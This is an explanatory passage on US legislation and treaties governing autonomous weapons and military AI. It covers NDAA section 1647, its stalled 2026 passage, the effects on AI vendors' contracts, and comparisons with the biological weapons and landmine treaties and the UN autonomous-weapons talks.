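Moving the decision from the director of operational testing to the under secretary for research and engineering weakened Kelly's version, because the director's office exists to find faults in weapons, while the under secretary is responsible for developing them. Both officials work for the Secretary, so even the director's certification would not have been fully independent. Kelly's bill also kept the phrase "when appropriate given system design", so certification would not have settled how much supervision a weapon needs.

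Senators Elissa Slotkin and Adam Schiff, both Democrats, introduced separate bills. Liang writes that the Senate committee's text has less specific protections against domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. The committee seems to have won Republican support for general human oversight by giving up some of the narrower limits that Anthropic had sought.

A reasonable argument for leaving details to the Pentagon is that a law fixing today's test methods could force engineers to keep repeating tests for years after they had become useless. William Bender, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, supports oversight of targeting software but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the hard part would be "loosening the restrictions in a timely fashion" as the technology improved. The argument is weaker for duties to keep records or let an operator stop an attack, since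 those should remain useful as AI improves.

### Still a bill in December

Neither version appears to have become law by early December 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), which covers events up to late July, reports that an attempt to bring S. 4784 to the Senate floor failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, when it needed 60 in favour. The House passed H.R. 8800 on 22 July by 216 votes to 212.

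The dispute was mostly about other issues. Democrats objected to the war in Iran and the size of the budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Senate Democrats block NDAA amid concerns on Iran war budget topline* (2026). House Republican leaders also tied their bill to a contested measure on voter eligibility. Kelly voted against the Senate bill in committee, citing its $1.15 trillion cost and a lack of transparency, even though it included his provision on human responsibility.

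In September the watchdog group POGO wrote that the House and Senate were about to start negotiating a final text, and that the Senate might begin with only its committee's version. A month later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged lawmakers to put strong AI limits in the bill. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists the committee and floor stages but no compromise text.

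A defence bill that is unfinished in December can still become law. Since fiscal 1977, Congress has enacted these annual acts an average of 45 days after the fiscal year begins on 1 October, and the fiscal 2026 act became law in December 2025. But negotiators can drop or rewrite any section, including 1647. Even a popular safeguard can wait months while lawmakers argue about the rest of a very large bill, and the Pentagon can rewrite its directive in the meantime.

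### What a statute would do to existing contracts

If section 1647 became law, it could restrict how vendors' products are used without any change to their contracts. Google, xAI and OpenAI have all agreed to lawful use, and some uses that are lawful today would become unlawful. A vendor would not need to persuade the Pentagon to accept a new red line, and the Pentagon could not avoid the limit by switching vendors.

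OpenAI might benefit more than the others. Its weapons clause depends on a rule that "requires human control", and the directive may not do that. Section 1647 would require systems, as far as practicable, to give operators enough information to "exercise functional control". OpenAI could then argue much more convincingly that the law requires human control. Because the reference in its contract is undated, it would include the new statute.

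The same Senate bill could also weaken vendors' bargaining power. Section 1637 would direct the Pentagon to favour arrangements that let it move data, models and programs between suppliers, making it easier to replace a vendor that insists on its own limits. The statutory limits and their loopholes would then matter more.

### Biological weapons, from policy to crime

A treaty can protect a policy that began as one president's decision. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced all methods of biological warfare and limited American research to defence. His advisers doubted the weapons' military value, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

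It was at first unclear whether the new policy covered toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. Toxins do not reproduce or spread from person to person, and some officials wanted to treat them as chemicals and keep them. Nixon added toxins to the ban in February 1970. In 1975 the Church committee revealed that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite the president's order.

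By then the United States had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or keep biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that lack a protective or other peaceful purpose. The ban depends on purpose rather than a list of agents, so it also covers organisms created after it was written. The treaty requires members to prohibit the same conduct at home.

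The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, which President George H. W. Bush signed in May 1990, made it a crime for anyone to knowingly make or keep a biological agent for use as a weapon. The maximum sentence is life in prison. Nixon's policy had bound officials through the chain of command, and a later president could have withdrawn it with a signature. A president who wanted such weapons now would also have to give the treaty's other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and persuade Congress to repeal the act.

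The convention has prevented neither violations nor disputes over its meaning. In 2001, The New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials called the work defensive, but some arms control experts thought it broke the treaty. The Soviet Union had done far worse, running a huge secret weapons programme after joining. The convention has no inspectors, so other members had little chance of proving the Soviet violation at the time.

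The American renunciation of biological weapons has lasted 57 years, but not only because of the treaty and the statute. Commanders also had little use for weapons that acted slowly and might infect their own troops. Autonomous drones are already useful in war, and armed forces expect to need more of them, so a treaty on them would have to survive much stronger military demand.

### The states that left the landmine treaty

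In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to leave the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 because they feared a Russian invasion and wanted mines to slow it down. Russia had never joined the treaty. The withdrawals of the three Baltic states took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February.

The treaty had bound these five countries for about 13 to 22 years, far longer than the 4.4-year median for American policies on strikes and weapons. The comparison is rough because it sets one government's policies against several countries' treaty membership. It also understates how long membership usually lasts, because it leaves out the roughly 160 countries that are still members.

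Leaving the treaty was also slower and more public than changing a policy at the Pentagon. The five governments argued their case in public, their parliaments voted, and each country then had to wait six months for its withdrawal to take effect. Hegseth loosened the American landmine rules at once, in a memo that the public learned of only from a leak. The treaty did not stop the withdrawals, but it gave opponents time to respond and kept it illegal for soldiers to lay the mines during the notice period.

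The treaty is meant to be hardest to leave during a war, when its rule matters most. If a country is at war when its six-month notice period ends, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war is over. Ukraine, which could not leave for this reason, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The treaty does not provide for suspension, and several members objected, but no court ordered Ukraine to comply.

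American presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress. In 2019, Congress required the government to give it 120 days' notice before announcing a withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights over its members' territory. The Trump administration announced the withdrawal in May 2020 without waiting, and the Justice Department later argued that the notice rule was unconstitutional. In the fiscal 2024 defence act, Congress barred any president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress, but nobody has yet tested that rule in court.

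### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to work out the elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group was to report to a review conference scheduled for November 2026. Even if the conference decided to start negotiating a treaty, governments would still have to draft, sign and ratify it.

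The group has worked on a two-part approach in which states would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use in line with the law of war and regulate the rest, for example by limiting their targets, duration and area of operation. Drafts have referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", which many other governments prefer, but keeps the flexible word "appropriate".

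The group also works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Russia has opposed a binding treaty, and the United States has long argued that existing law is enough. The United States voted for UN General Assembly resolutions on these weapons in 2023 and 2024, then voted against one in 2025 after Trump returned to office. American diplomacy on this subject has therefore changed with the presidency, while the directive's human judgment standard has stayed the same.

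Supporters of a treaty could negotiate in another forum, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s after consensus talks produced only limited rules. They could finish faster and agree on a stricter text without Russia or the United States, but that treaty would not bind the Pentagon. It might still affect American vendors and commanders indirectly, if allies refused to buy certain weapons or to allow their use from allied territory.

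The United States launched a voluntary alternative, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in February 2023. More than 50 countries have endorsed it. They commit to train operators, test systems, have senior officials oversee high-risk uses, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The commitments may help officials who want better safeguards, but a government can ignore them without breaking the law.

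The declaration's text changed within nine months. The February version called on states to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. The version that other countries endorsed in November 2023 left this out. A vendor whose contract incorporated the declaration by dynamic reference would then have lost its clearest rule on human control.
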